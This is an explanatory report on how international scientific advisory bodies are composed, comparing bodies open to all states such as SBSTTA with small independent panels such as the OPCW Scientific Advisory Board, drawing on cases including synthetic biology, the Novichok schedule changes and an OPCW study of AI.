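# Who sits on international scientific advisory bodies for emerging technologies: open membership and small independent panels

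## What scientific advisory bodies do and who can hold a seat

An international scientific advisory body is a standing group that assesses scientific evidence for governments or an international organisation but makes no binding decisions. Some serve a single treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the worldwide ban on those weapons, has a Scientific Advisory Board that tracks new technology, assesses proposed inspection methods and advises when a state wants to change the treaty's lists of chemicals. Others serve the United Nations as a whole. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly created in 1955, reviews evidence on radiation exposure and disease, and international agencies rely on its evaluations when they write safety standards. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent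 International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which must produce one summary report a year.

The advice can come very close to a decision without being one. IISD's *CBD Subsidiary Bodies Focus on GBF Implementation Progress Monitoring* reports that the scientific body of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted ten recommendations at its latest meeting. All ten went to the treaty's governing conference, where governments decide what to do with them.

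Treaties on fast-moving technologies especially need this kind of help, because the science changes much faster than the text. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, counted 492 publications on biotechnology in 1990 and 3,519 in 2018, while the number of countries publishing on the subject rose from 31 to 113. The treaty defines a biological weapon by the intent behind it, so it still covers agents that nobody had imagined in 1972. But new techniques can change how useful such weapons look to an attacker, undermine export controls or make outbreaks easier to detect, and somebody has to work out which of these is happening. Of the 42 countries bound by the treaty that answered the study's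 survey, 39 wanted a systematic way to do this. The treaty had 183 parties at the time and answering was voluntary, so the survey probably overstates support for the idea.

### State or person, fixed or unlimited

Whether a state or a person holds a seat is a separate question from whether the number of seats is fixed. Arguments about membership tend to combine the two into a single choice between "open" and "closed".

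When a state holds a seat, it chooses its delegate, can send someone else next time and can tell the delegate what to say. Individual members normally serve in a personal capacity, which means they speak for themselves and take no instructions from a government or employer. Government employees can still serve in this way. OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) expressly allow members from defence and military organisations, and the 2025 members listed on OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page include a research director at Sweden's defence research agency.

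Put together, the two questions yield four types of body in practice.

In a body open to all states, also called an open-ended body, every state that belongs to the treaty or organisation may send delegates of its choice. One example is the Convention on Biological Diversity's Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice (SBSTTA). Article 25 of the convention opens SBSTTA to all parties, of which there were 196 (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025), and asks them to send government representatives competent in the field, but nobody checks whether they are.

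UNSCEAR has a fixed set of seats held by states. It began with 15 countries and now has 31, each of which sends a national delegation, according to UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024). Other states can join only if the General Assembly enlarges the committee, which makes membership diplomatically valuable. When the Assembly discussed ways to make room for new members, India said it would not share its seat with a neighbour, according to a UN meeting summary. Expert groups do the scientific work. For example, 37 specialists from 17 countries prepared the committee's evaluation of second cancers after radiotherapy.

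A limited panel has a fixed number of seats held by individuals. Most have between 7 and 40 members. The European Union's Scientific Advice Mechanism has 7 chief advisors, the OPCW board 25 and the UN's AI panel 40.

The remaining type is a body of states that commissions independent authors. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and its counterpart for biodiversity is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). In both, governments help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports, as Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A related design, called hybrid or two-tier, divides the work between an open-ended body and a standing limited panel.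 The new UN-backed panel on chemicals, waste and pollution has features of both types, with states as members and an Interdisciplinary Expert Committee.

For individual seats, nomination and appointment are separate powers. States nominate candidates for the OPCW board, and the organisation's Director-General appoints the members. For the AI panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) prescribe an open call, from which the Secretary-General draws up a list of 40 for the Assembly to appoint. The World Health Organization's European office issues an open call for its own advisory board, then selects and appoints the members itself for renewable two-year terms.

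The table compares nine bodies, two of which are short-lived groups working under a larger body. The OPCW calls its version a temporary working group, made up of specialists who study one question to a deadline. The equivalent groups under the Convention on Biological Diversity follow its *Consolidated Modus Operandi of the Subsidiary Body*, an old text to which UNEP still refers readers. *Quick Views*, from IPEN, a network of environmental groups, describes the chemicals panel's rules as of February 2026, and the UN registration page for that month's meeting defines the panel's membership.

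| Body | Seats | Who nominates | Who appoints | Term | Who approves the output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSTTA (biodiversity) | All 196 parties | Each party | Each party | None for delegates; two meetings for officers | SBSTTA adopts recommendations; the Conference of the Parties decides | Convention on Biological Diversity |
| Biodiversity expert groups | Up to 15 party nominees, plus some from organisations | Parties | Executive Secretary, with SBSTTA's officers | Life of the group | SBSTTA draws conclusions, usually after peer review | Convention on Biological Diversity |
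| UNSCEAR (radiation) | 31 states | Each member state names its delegation | General Assembly admits the states | None for states; two sessions for officers | The committee | UNSCEAR |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | 25 people | States parties | Director-General, after consulting states | Three years, at most two in a row | The board, by consensus, recording minority views | OPCW |
| OPCW temporary working groups | No set number | States parties, the board or its members | Director-General | Deadline in the mandate | The group; the board comments but cannot alter the report | OPCW |
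| UN AI panel | 40 people | Open call; Secretary-General recommends | General Assembly | Three years | The panel; no approval step for states | UN General Assembly |
| IPCC (climate) | Member states, plus authors | Each state, for its delegates | Governments, for the leadership | Assessment cycle of six to seven years | Governments approve the summary | Council on Foreign Relations |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | Member states, plus authors | Each state, for its delegates | Governments, for the leadership | Assessment cycle of about three years | Governments approve the summary | Council on Foreign Relations |
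| Chemicals, waste and pollution panel | All UN member and observer states | Each state, for its delegates | Plenary elects the officers | None for states | Clearance procedure in draft, February 2026 | IPEN |

Governments have some control over every body in the table, but they exercise it at different stages. They nominate the candidates for the OPCW board but have no vote on its report. In the IPCC, they approve the summary at the end. The number of seats alone is therefore a poor guide to how much control states keep.

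### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Most writing on these bodies judges them by their credibility, relevance and legitimacy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defined these criteria at length, and *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) brought them to a wide scientific readership. Information is credible if its audience sees it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant ("salience" in the original papers) if it bears on a choice the audience faces, at the right time and scale. The process that produced it is legitimate if the audience sees it as unbiased, fair and duly attentive to the audience's interests and circumstances.

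All three depend on who is judging, so the same report can satisfy one audience and fail with another. Advice that is too weak on any one of them tends to go unused, however strong it is on the others. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which governments largely ignored because it addressed questions that held little interest for them. In the early IPCC, participants from developing countries began to question an assessment that included so few scientists from those countries.

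Membership matters so much because it affects how people judge both credibility and legitimacy. People who cannot check the science themselves judge its credibility by indirect signs, including who took part, and judge legitimacy by who took part and who did not. If a panel of researchers gives seats to government delegates, its questions will probably become more relevant, because delegates know what their ministers have to decide. But some readers will suspect that politics shaped the answers, so credibility will fall. Removing the delegates reverses both effects and may also reduce legitimacy, because states without a voice can call the process unfair.

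A body can sometimes improve all three qualities without trading one for another. Adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment dominated by scientists from the global North can bring in knowledge the group lacked, improve the questions it asks and give more people a stake in the answer. Dividing the work can also help. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state officials set the questions for a model of a shrinking aquifer. Federal and university scientists then built the model under peer review, which gave the farmers usable answers without involving them in the hydrology.

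The framework's four case studies were water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. None concerns a disarmament treaty, and Cash and colleagues say they have found no formula for balancing the three criteria. Applying the framework to seats on a treaty body is a reasonable extrapolation, and others have made similar ones. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) used the criteria to study that organisation's expert committees.

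### The case for openness and the case for a small panel

Governments find it easier to accept advice that they helped produce. In an open body, a state that dislikes a conclusion has had the chance to argue against it, and nobody has to justify leaving countries out. Openness can also improve the science. Revill and colleagues note that open groups draw on a wider range of expertise and so can cover more topics, which matters more now that over a hundred countries publish on biotechnology, up from about thirty. In the talks on the UN's AI panel, the bloc of developing countries asked for a light link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, and for more say over nominations. Oweke, who reports this for the Council on Foreign Relations, negotiated for that bloc, so he is well informed but also a party to the dispute. Open membership does little for a country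 that cannot afford to send a specialist.

Members of a small panel can be chosen for their expertise, whereas states decide who sits on an open body. Revill and colleagues warn that an open body's discussions may drift away from technical matters as a result. The 40 members of the UN's AI panel were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Small groups are also cheaper and easier to run, and members who take no instructions are freer to report findings their own governments would dislike. But Revill and colleagues think a group of fewer than ten will lack both geographical spread and a full range of disciplines. Even a 40-seat panel leaves about 150 of the UN's 193 member states without a national on it.

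The arguments for open membership are most persuasive when a body is choosing its questions and when it reports its answers to governments, while those for a small panel are most persuasive in between, when it weighs the evidence. A designer who separates these stages can give states and scientists different roles in each.

### The order of decisions

The designer of an advisory body first decides its audience and task. Revill and colleagues point out that scientists are not necessarily well placed to recommend policy, and one state in their survey regarded balanced geographical representation as a precondition for any body that makes recommendations. A group that only analyses evidence can have a narrower membership. Once the task is clear, the designer can decide whether states or individuals hold the seats, and how many seats there should be. The next decisions cover nomination, appointment,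 length of term and the rules on conflicts of interest. The designer then decides how members reach their findings, what happens when a minority disagrees, and who approves the text. The strictest approval procedure is line-by-line approval, in which government delegates must agree on each sentence of a report's summary. The designer's last decision is how to test whether the body works, though it is better to settle this before the first report appears.

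Each choice limits the others, and governments do not always make them in this order. They fixed the size of the UN's AI panel in a resolution without specifying how the panel would get its rules of procedure, an omission Oweke attributes to political expediency. They created the chemicals panel in June 2025, but its conflict-of-interest policy and its procedure for clearing reports were still drafts when its plenary first met in February 2026. At that meeting, representatives of Indigenous Peoples were still asking for dedicated seats on the expert committee (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

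## Opening the seats to every state

SBSTTA, the scientific body of the Convention on Biological Diversity, has been open to every party since its first meeting in 1995. Its advice passes through several stages, and scientists do most of their work on it before the delegates arrive.

### From a question to a recommendation

The Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body, meets every two years and sets most of the questions SBSTTA considers. The secretariat turns them into an agenda with the help of SBSTTA's bureau, which has two officers from each of the UN's five regional groups. The secretariat then writes a paper on each item. *Institutional dynamics of science-policy interfaces in international biodiversity governance* (Koetz, 2011) describes this stage in detail, in a chapter Koetz first published in 2008 with Peter Bridgewater, Sybille van den Hove and Bernd Siebenhüner.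 Each secretariat paper has at most 15 pages and includes proposed recommendations already worded as a draft decision, so delegates start with a text to amend.

Staff may search the literature, hire consultants, hold a workshop or ask the contact person in each government when they write the paper. For a hard technical question, the parties can create an ad hoc technical expert group. This is a small group of specialists, mostly party nominees, who work only on that task. Reviewers comment on the draft, but Koetz and his co-authors found that staff relied on their own networks to find those reviewers.

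Under the working rules, papers should be online three months before the meeting. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), a secretariat paper for the meeting that opened on 27 July, is dated June. Such delays leave a small ministry with much less time to consult its own scientists.

That meeting, SBSTTA's twenty-eighth, lasted six days in Nairobi. Parties submitted 175 written statements beforehand, and observers submitted 63, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). When delegations disagree, the chair can send an item to a contact group, a smaller negotiation with two co-chairs. Delegates there put square brackets around any text they cannot agree on. SBSTTA can adopt a recommendation that still contains brackets, and the Conference of the Parties then has to settle the bracketed text.

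Between 1995 and 2007 SBSTTA adopted around 1,300 individual recommendations. The conference accepted about 60 per cent unchanged and another 30 per cent in part or with minor changes. Those it rejected mostly concerned money, the role of other international forums, or what governments should do at home. Some people in the convention's circles took these figures as proof that SBSTTA was doing its job, but its past, present and future chairs were less sure. After a meeting in Paris they pointed out that acceptance by the conference does not make a recommendation scientifically credible. The same governments sit in both bodies, often represented by the same people, so a high acceptance rate may mean only that SBSTTA has learned what governments will accept.

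### Who fills the seats

When Koetz and his co-authors wrote, the average meeting drew about 500 people. About 60 per cent of the delegates came from environment ministries, 10 to 20 per cent from ministries of fisheries, agriculture and forestry, and 5 to 10 per cent from foreign ministries. Only about 7 per cent came directly from universities and research institutes. These figures show where delegates worked, not what they had trained in, and an environment ministry may well send a good ecologist. But critics complained that delegations lacked technical expertise, especially those from developing countries.

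One national delegate said their country had at first sent only scientists, who "got pulled over the table by diplomats", so it began to send negotiators too. Once a few states do this, any state that sends only scientists is at a disadvantage, and the membership can drift away from science without anyone choosing it.

Having to produce a draft decision also leads delegates to bargain over its wording. SBSTTA's rules allow a majority vote, but delegates decide by consensus because they want recommendations that the conference will accept in full. One participant argued that if delegates cannot agree in SBSTTA, they are even less likely to agree at the conference.

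Many delegates also distrusted the papers. In a survey that Siebenhüner published in 2006, about half of respondents considered the secretariat's information relevant to their work and scientifically credible, but only about a third considered it politically neutral. The secretariat works for the parties, and delegates and staff told the researchers that it sometimes softened its papers in anticipation of what parties would say.

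A 2007 dispute over biofuels is especially relevant to designing a body on new technology. SBSTTA had just gained the power to take up emerging issues without waiting for a request from the conference, a change meant to speed up its work, and it chose biofuels first. Some delegations called the secretariat's paper biased and refused to negotiate from its draft recommendations. The paper itself questioned whether SBSTTA had the authority to treat the issue in this way. In the end, delegates began work on clearer procedures for adding such issues, which the researchers expected to increase the parties' control. The new power had probably made SBSTTA more cautious.

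The parties still had reasons to keep the body open. During the treaty negotiations, developing countries, which hold an estimated four-fifths of the world's biodiversity, doubted that a scientific body would represent them. They had fewer scientists to send, and "science" in that setting meant mainly conservation biology, much of it North American. That field had little to offer on their worries about development and sovereignty. They accepted the body only after other countries agreed to drop a list of globally important biodiversity from the treaty.

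Koetz and his co-authors conclude that SBSTTA is political for good reasons and should stay so. They think forcing it to look more scientific would hide the bargaining without ending it. They would rather bring in independent science from outside and let delegates argue openly about the choices it leaves open. They give another reason, besides its unhelpful questions, why governments ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment: the parties were wary of any authoritative source they did not control, and this one was written mostly by western natural scientists.

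The study draws on documents, direct observation, informal conversations and eight detailed interviews, so it is stronger evidence of how the mechanisms work than of how common they are. It also does not compare the body with a smaller one doing the same job. But similar complaints have continued. Down To Earth's *Panama meeting* reports that delegates at the October 2025 session failed to produce a clear set of recommendations for the next conference.

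### Following synthetic biology

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have been considering synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to genes, cells and whole organisms, for more than a decade. In 2014 they created an expert group on it and an open online forum to support the group. In 2016, according to the convention's own account, they acknowledged the group's working definition of the field as "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology".

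In 2018 the parties agreed that they needed regular horizon scanning, a search for new developments that starts early enough for governments to prepare. They took four more years to set it up. According to the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours a precautionary approach to biotechnology, one government tried to postpone the subject again at the 2022 conference, arguing that the latest expert group had not agreed on whether synthetic biology was a "new and emerging issue".

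The attempt failed, and the Third World Network reports that the conference created a multidisciplinary expert group, which assessed five topics, including the use of artificial intelligence and machine learning. The argument then resumed. The Third World Network also reports that SBSTTA sent the 2024 conference a heavily bracketed draft, and that negotiators there discussed a "thematic action plan" on training, technology transfer and shared knowledge. Decision 16/21 of the Convention on Biological Diversity provided for the plan and set up another expert group.

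This latest group worked much as one would expect technical specialists to. Before it discussed capacity-building, for instance, its members heard presentations from a Belarusian genetics institute and from the secretariat, as its report for the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) records. It put forward five subjects for closer study:

- artificial intelligence and computational biology
- bioremediation and water uses
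- artificial cells and synthetic genomes
- conservation uses
- the engineering of microbial communities

Groups with a stake in the debate drew opposite lessons from the report. *CBD* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2026), an article for the Third World Network, treats it as a "reality check" because it lists few current benefits for biodiversity, some of which members of the group disputed, and a wide range of possible risks. *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026), a position paper from the Gene Drive Network, which supports research on gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations), uses the same report as evidence of the field's promise. The network wanted parties to gain the capacity to develop these technologies "rather than additional assessments or dedicated horizon-scanning exercises". A body open to all states has to deal with both readings because governments already hold them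 when they arrive.

Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed a further expert group when SBSTTA took up the subject in July 2026. Panama said the group would not be a responsible use of resources. Australia and New Zealand had proposed in writing to end the process. Sirinathsinghji and Lim name 15 parties on the other side, counting the European Union as one. A contact group, the chair's usual way of handling such disagreements, met four times. It spent three sessions on the action plan without getting through the whole text, and the fourth, on the draft decision, was the most contentious.

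The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), the recommendation that SBSTTA adopted on 1 August, is a good example of negotiated advice. A bracket opens before the first numbered paragraph. The text inside leaves undecided whether the conference "adopts" or "takes note of" a plan, and whether that plan is "voluntary". The proposed expert group and each of its tasks are also in brackets, and an alternative paragraph declares the group unnecessary. One of those tasks was to develop a sound method for judging the benefits and harms of particular applications. SBSTTA did not get past disagreeing over whether another body should study that technical question.

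The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity described the meeting more positively in its press release *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026), which lists synthetic biology among the subjects on which parties "found widespread consensus". This may be fair to the parts of the plan that most governments supported, but it describes the text they adopted poorly.

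The parties met in Yerevan that October and adopted a decision on synthetic biology, one of nearly 50 that the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists in general terms. An open system can therefore reach decisions even on a subject that divides its members. But eight years after the parties agreed that scanning should be regular, SBSTTA could not reach consensus on recommending that it continue.

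### Whether to "welcome" a report

The climate convention has a similar open body, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA). The UNFCCC secretariat's *Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA)* describes it as a link between expert sources such as the IPCC and the needs of the governing conference. SBSTA receives the main scientific assessments but does not write them.

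In 2015 governments invited the IPCC to report on global warming of 1.5 °C. The IPCC published the report in October 2018, after governments had approved its summary. Two months later, at its meeting in Katowice, Poland, SBSTA had to decide how to acknowledge the report. Small island states and many others wanted to "welcome" it, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The American government explained that welcoming the report would amount to endorsing it.

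SBSTA, a body of nearly 200 parties, decides by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes if no party formally objects. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so the chair could not call a vote when consensus failed. SBSTA's own parent conference had requested the report, but the session ended without a conclusion on it. Under the draft rules of procedure, the unfinished item moved to the next session.

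A week later the governing conference got around the problem by welcoming the report's "timely completion" and inviting countries to use the information in it. At its next session, in June 2019, SBSTA thanked the IPCC and closed the agenda item.

The objectors had blocked a sentence about the report, but they could not withdraw or alter the report because a different body had already published it. In a body that writes its own assessments, the same objection could have kept the findings from appearing. It is therefore much safer for an open body that decides by consensus to receive scientific assessments than to write them.

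Delegates to SBSTTA's February 2008 meeting also argued over whether to "welcome", "take note of" or "adopt" scientific reports, and the session left much of its text in brackets. In 2026 some delegates in a contact group objected to repeating the main messages of a global progress report because they thought that would amount to endorsing them. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the compromise was a recommendation that welcomes the report "with appreciation" but only notes its messages.

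These arguments matter because a government that has welcomed a finding can expect others to cite this in negotiations over money or targets. But the arguments take up time in a meeting that governments set up to discuss evidence, and specialists have little to contribute to them.

### Adding a small panel on desertification

The UN Convention to Combat Desertification allows something close to a before-and-after comparison. Its Committee on Science and Technology is open to all parties, on almost the same terms as the Convention on Biological Diversity's SBSTTA. For the 2006 meeting of SBSTTA chairs, the biodiversity secretariat compared the open science bodies of the three Rio conventions in *Information on the processes and operations of scientific bodies of Rio Conventions* (2006).

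The desertification committee disappointed its own members. Critics complained that too few delegates were scientists and that there was no reliable way for research on drylands to inform the treaty's decisions. The parties conceded much of this in the ten-year strategy adopted in 2007, which listed a weak scientific basis among the main obstacles to carrying out the treaty. They first tried to improve the open committee by attaching scientific conferences to some of its sessions from 2009, which brought researchers to the delegates but did not change who held the seats.

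In 2013 the parties added a Science-Policy Interface, a panel of about 20 people that combines officers of the committee with independent scientists and a few observers. It works between sessions on questions the parties set and sends its conclusions to the open committee, which still negotiates the draft decisions.

The panel is best known for its framework for "land degradation neutrality", the aim that countries restore at least as much land as is newly degraded. It sets out how to measure a starting point and count losses against gains. The panel finished it in 2017, while more than a hundred countries were setting voluntary neutrality targets. The parties have since renewed the panel's mandate, including at their conference in Riyadh in December 2024.

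This is fairly good evidence that a small panel can give an open committee something usable to discuss. It is a much weaker test of membership rules, because the strategy, the conferences and a new global target on land all arrived in the same decade, and any of them could have improved the advice. The parties' renewal of the panel shows that they find it useful, or at least harmless, but doesn't establish that its scientific work is good. The panel also did not satisfy everyone. IISD (2022) cites calls for an "IPCC for land", including one from 2019, six years after the parties had created the panel.

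### Cyber security moves the other way

UN talks on cyber security began in small groups and later opened to every state. The talks covered how states should behave in cyberspace, and governments chose the experts who took part, often diplomats. Because the talks were closer to a negotiation than to a scientific panel, someone designing an advisory body can learn more from them about legitimacy than about the quality of evidence.

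The first group of governmental experts, in 2004, had members from 15 states. Later groups grew to 20 and then 25 members, and every group included the five permanent members of the Security Council. The small format had mixed results. In 2013 a group of 15 agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace, and in 2015 a group of 20 agreed on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. But the groups of 2004–05 and 2016–17 ended without agreeing on a report.

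States outside the groups objected that a handful of governments were writing rules for all of them. Their case became stronger when the General Assembly called on every member state to be guided by the 2015 report, because more than 170 of them had no expert in the group that wrote it. They could comment once the report was published, but by then the wording was fixed.

In 2018 Russia sponsored a resolution for a working group open to all UN members, to make the process "more democratic, inclusive and transparent". The United States and most European countries voted against it and backed a sixth small group. Both sides had motives besides inclusion, and Russia expected more support for new treaty rules in a larger group. The Assembly adopted both resolutions, so from 2019 two bodies of very different size worked on nearly the same questions.

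Both groups reached consensus in 2021. In the open group, the whole UN membership endorsed the existing norms for the first time, and many governments that had never taken part in these talks set out their positions. The group did little to develop the norms, and it moved contested matters, including proposals for new binding rules, into a summary that the chair issued on his own responsibility. The group of 25 went into more detail. It explained what states should do under each norm, and it recognised that humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, a point the open group had left out of its agreed conclusions. The comparison is unusually direct, though the group of 25 could build on the agreement that the open group had reached two months earlier.

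A second open group ran from 2021 to 2025. It set up a worldwide directory of contacts whom governments can call during a cyber incident, which works better the more countries join. It also agreed on a permanent successor open to all states. But any government could object to a company or civil society group attending the 2021–2025 meetings, and governments did so often enough to keep out organisations with technical knowledge that many delegations lacked.

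The order of events may matter. Small groups wrote the norms over more than a decade, and the open group then gave them a standing that 25 states could not. It is hard to know whether all the UN's members would have agreed on those norms if they had drafted them together from the start, but the slow pace of the open talks on anything new suggests they would not have.

### Signs of lost focus and attempts to restore it

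The earliest warning that a meeting is failing is probably a change in its delegations, because negotiators start to replace scientists well before the failure is visible. Later signs are easier to spot. Delegates spend sessions arguing over verbs, leave the technical passages in brackets as not yet agreed, and repeat the same debate at the governing conference a few months later. Revill and colleagues cite a review that found similar problems in the Biological Weapons Convention's open expert meetings, where non-specialists contributed too much and topics were fixed five years in advance.

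SBSTTA has tried many remedies. Its officers have shortened agendas, picked one or two subjects for deeper review, and added expert talks and poster sessions. They have also encouraged delegates to offer the conference several options when they cannot reach consensus, but delegates have mostly kept writing a single text. Its chairs once suggested that SBSTTA write only conclusions and let the secretariat turn these into draft decisions. Koetz and his co-authors report that parties vehemently rejected this because they did not trust the secretariat with the wording. The parties were also unwilling to leave all drafting to the conference, whose agenda was already overloaded.

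The parties have also moved political subjects to other bodies, creating one on implementation in 2014 and another on Indigenous Peoples and traditional knowledge in 2024. The talks on synthetic biology give reason to doubt that this leaves SBSTTA with only technical questions. Both SBSTTA and the implementation body discussed the subject in the summer of 2026, and Sirinathsinghji and Lim found the talks in the implementation body less contentious. Governments had disagreed most sharply over assessment and monitoring, which are the work of a scientific body.

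Koetz and his co-authors proposed that delegates discuss the substance when they meet and negotiate the text online afterwards. This would at least keep the search for agreed wording from taking up the week when specialists are present, although a ministry with two staff might struggle to follow months of online negotiation. Bridgewater and Kim (2025) address the number of bodies in *Better use of the world's expertise in navigating the polycrisis*, where they discuss clustering the science bodies that environmental treaties have set up separately.

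The most substantial remedy in the 2008 paper was an independent source of assessments outside the convention. Governments founded one, IPBES, in 2012, so SBSTTA no longer has to rely so heavily on its own secretariat's papers. SBSTTA still negotiates what to say about the assessments, which were on its agenda in Nairobi.

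## Limiting the seats to a small panel of individuals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, almost as many as the Convention on Biological Diversity, but its Scientific Advisory Board has only 25 members, who do not represent governments. France proposed a body of this kind in 1987, while states were still negotiating the treaty. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, France argued in 1989 that science transcends national interests and could therefore provide an objective view of new developments. Other governments agreed to include the board in the treaty partly because the drafters deliberately left it unclear whether the states or the OPCW's Director-General would control it. A preparatory commission failed to settle that question between 1993 and 1997, and the parties agreed on the board's terms of reference only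 in December 1997, under a deadline they had set themselves.

### How the board gets its members and its questions

The OPCW's published terms of reference give the Director-General most of the practical control over the board. The Director-General appoints its members, writes its rules of procedure and receives its reports. The states' main protection is that the Director-General can appoint only people they have nominated.

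Each state could nominate up to two people for the four seats that fell vacant in 2024. OPCW's *Call for Nominations to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2024) asked any state that named two to include a woman. The secretariat can also tell states what expertise the board lacks. OPCW's *Call for Nominations to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2009) suggested that states nominate people who knew industrial chemistry, new production processes, or how to make and screen new biologically active compounds. But states do not have to follow such suggestions, and if none does, the Director-General has no suitable candidate to appoint.

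The Director-General also usually sets the questions, although Revill and colleagues found that the board has often proposed topics that working groups then took up. After a session, the Director-General writes a formal response to the board's report (for example, OPCW, 2025, on the April 2025 session) and sends it to the Executive Council, the 41 states that supervise the organisation between annual conferences. Governments therefore receive the advice together with the view of the official who would have to act on it.

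### From a question about nerve agents to a change in the treaty

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but Novichok agents were not on its schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and inspectors can check. The Director-General asked the board for advice on new types of nerve agents, and the secretariat asked governments for information about them. The board replied in July.

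The board could advise on changes to the schedules, but only a state could propose one. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. Russia then proposed a longer list. After a year of negotiation, the parties adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, with Russia's in a reduced form, and the additions took effect in June 2020. They were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997.

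The board answered within four months of the attack, and governments took another sixteen months to decide. It is hard to say how much the answer influenced them. The attack had already given several governments a strong motive to act, and the states that led the negotiations had their own defence laboratories. The advice was probably most useful to the many parties without such laboratories, which would otherwise have had to rely on what Britain and its allies, or Russia, told them.

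### Borrowing specialists for a study of AI

The board's 25 members cannot cover every field that bears on chemical weapons, so it depends on temporary working groups. It had followed AI through a 2017 workshop that touched on the subject, a section in its 2018 report to the parties and another workshop in 2022. In May 2024 it recommended a temporary working group on AI (OPCW, 2025). The group worked through 2025, and its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026.

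Only three of the group's 15 members sat on the board at the time. One of them, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting firm Accenture, chaired the group, because the rules require a board member to do so. Most of the others were academic chemists and computer scientists, but the group also included an officer from the Austrian army's centre for defence against chemical and other unconventional weapons, a researcher from Google DeepMind and an employee of Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical syntheses. The group held three full meetings and spoke online every two weeks for much of the year. It used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine members' contributions into draft text.

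The Director-General asked the group fairly concrete questions, including which AI applications were mature enough for the OPCW to use and what warning signs might reveal that someone was misusing AI. The group made 16 recommendations. It wanted the secretariat to build an AI system, with human review, to process the declarations that states file about their chemical activities. It also proposed hiring data scientists and listing signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms. The secretariat can start on much of this without a new treaty decision, though it will need money.

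The OPCW report is much more useful than SBSTTA's bracketed recommendation on synthetic biology. The comparison slightly favors the small group, though, because its members did not have to settle who would pay or which governments would accept new obligations. The report was also published 22 months after the board's recommendation, which is a long time in AI. The group concluded that no single, time-limited assessment would be enough, and its first recommendation was to keep monitoring the field.

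Funding is another weak point. When the parties created the board, they agreed to pay for travel to its annual meeting and said that any other meetings must cost the OPCW nothing. The AI group thanked the European Union and the United States for financial support, and China hosted the group's June meeting in Shanghai. This support does not suggest that the donors shaped the findings, but the board may find it difficult to set up a group on a subject that no donor cares about.

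The industry members also had interests in the subject. The report recommends that the secretariat keep a list of companies selling AI tools for chemical synthesis and warn them about the risks. An employee of one such company, Chemical.AI, was in the group, and a colleague of his spoke at the Shanghai meeting. People who build these tools know things about them that an academic chemist may not, which is a good reason to invite them. Members must disclose to the Director-General anything that might affect their impartiality, but the terms of reference do not require anyone to publish the disclosures, so outsiders have to trust that someone reviewed them.

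### What happens inside the board

The closest study of how the board works is Smallwood's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Truth, science and chemical weapons*, which draws on an extended placement at the OPCW, interviews and documents. Smallwood found that governments often brought science into an argument to speed up a policy, slow it down or steer attention elsewhere.

She also found that some members kept or developed very close relationships with their national delegations. Serving in a personal capacity does not prevent such contact, which can be useful because scientists who talk to delegates learn what the delegates need to know. It becomes a problem when the scientists also learn which answer the delegates would prefer. If a member works at a government laboratory and needs the same government's nomination for a second term, knowing this may be enough to influence the advice, even if no one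 gives an order.

Smallwood also found that the way somebody poses a question to a board "influences directly the types of advice the board will be able to render". The AI group's report is a plausible example. The group's terms of reference covered misuse, but they also included a question about which applications the OPCW could use, and seven of the report's 16 recommendations are about AI tools that the secretariat should build, adopt or look into. A group asked only how AI might help someone make a chemical weapon would probably have written a very different report.

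Governments can also send a board questions that are not really scientific. Revill and colleagues cite an observer who wrote in 2001 that people had come to see the OPCW board as a "dumping ground" for awkward problems that only looked technical. To try to prevent this, the European Union's Scientific Advice Mechanism uses a scoping paper before work begins to define the question and check that scientists can reasonably answer it.

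Because of term limits, almost all the members Smallwood observed must have left by now, so her thesis is not good evidence about the present board. But the incentives she described mostly remain, since states still nominate the members and some members still work for governments.

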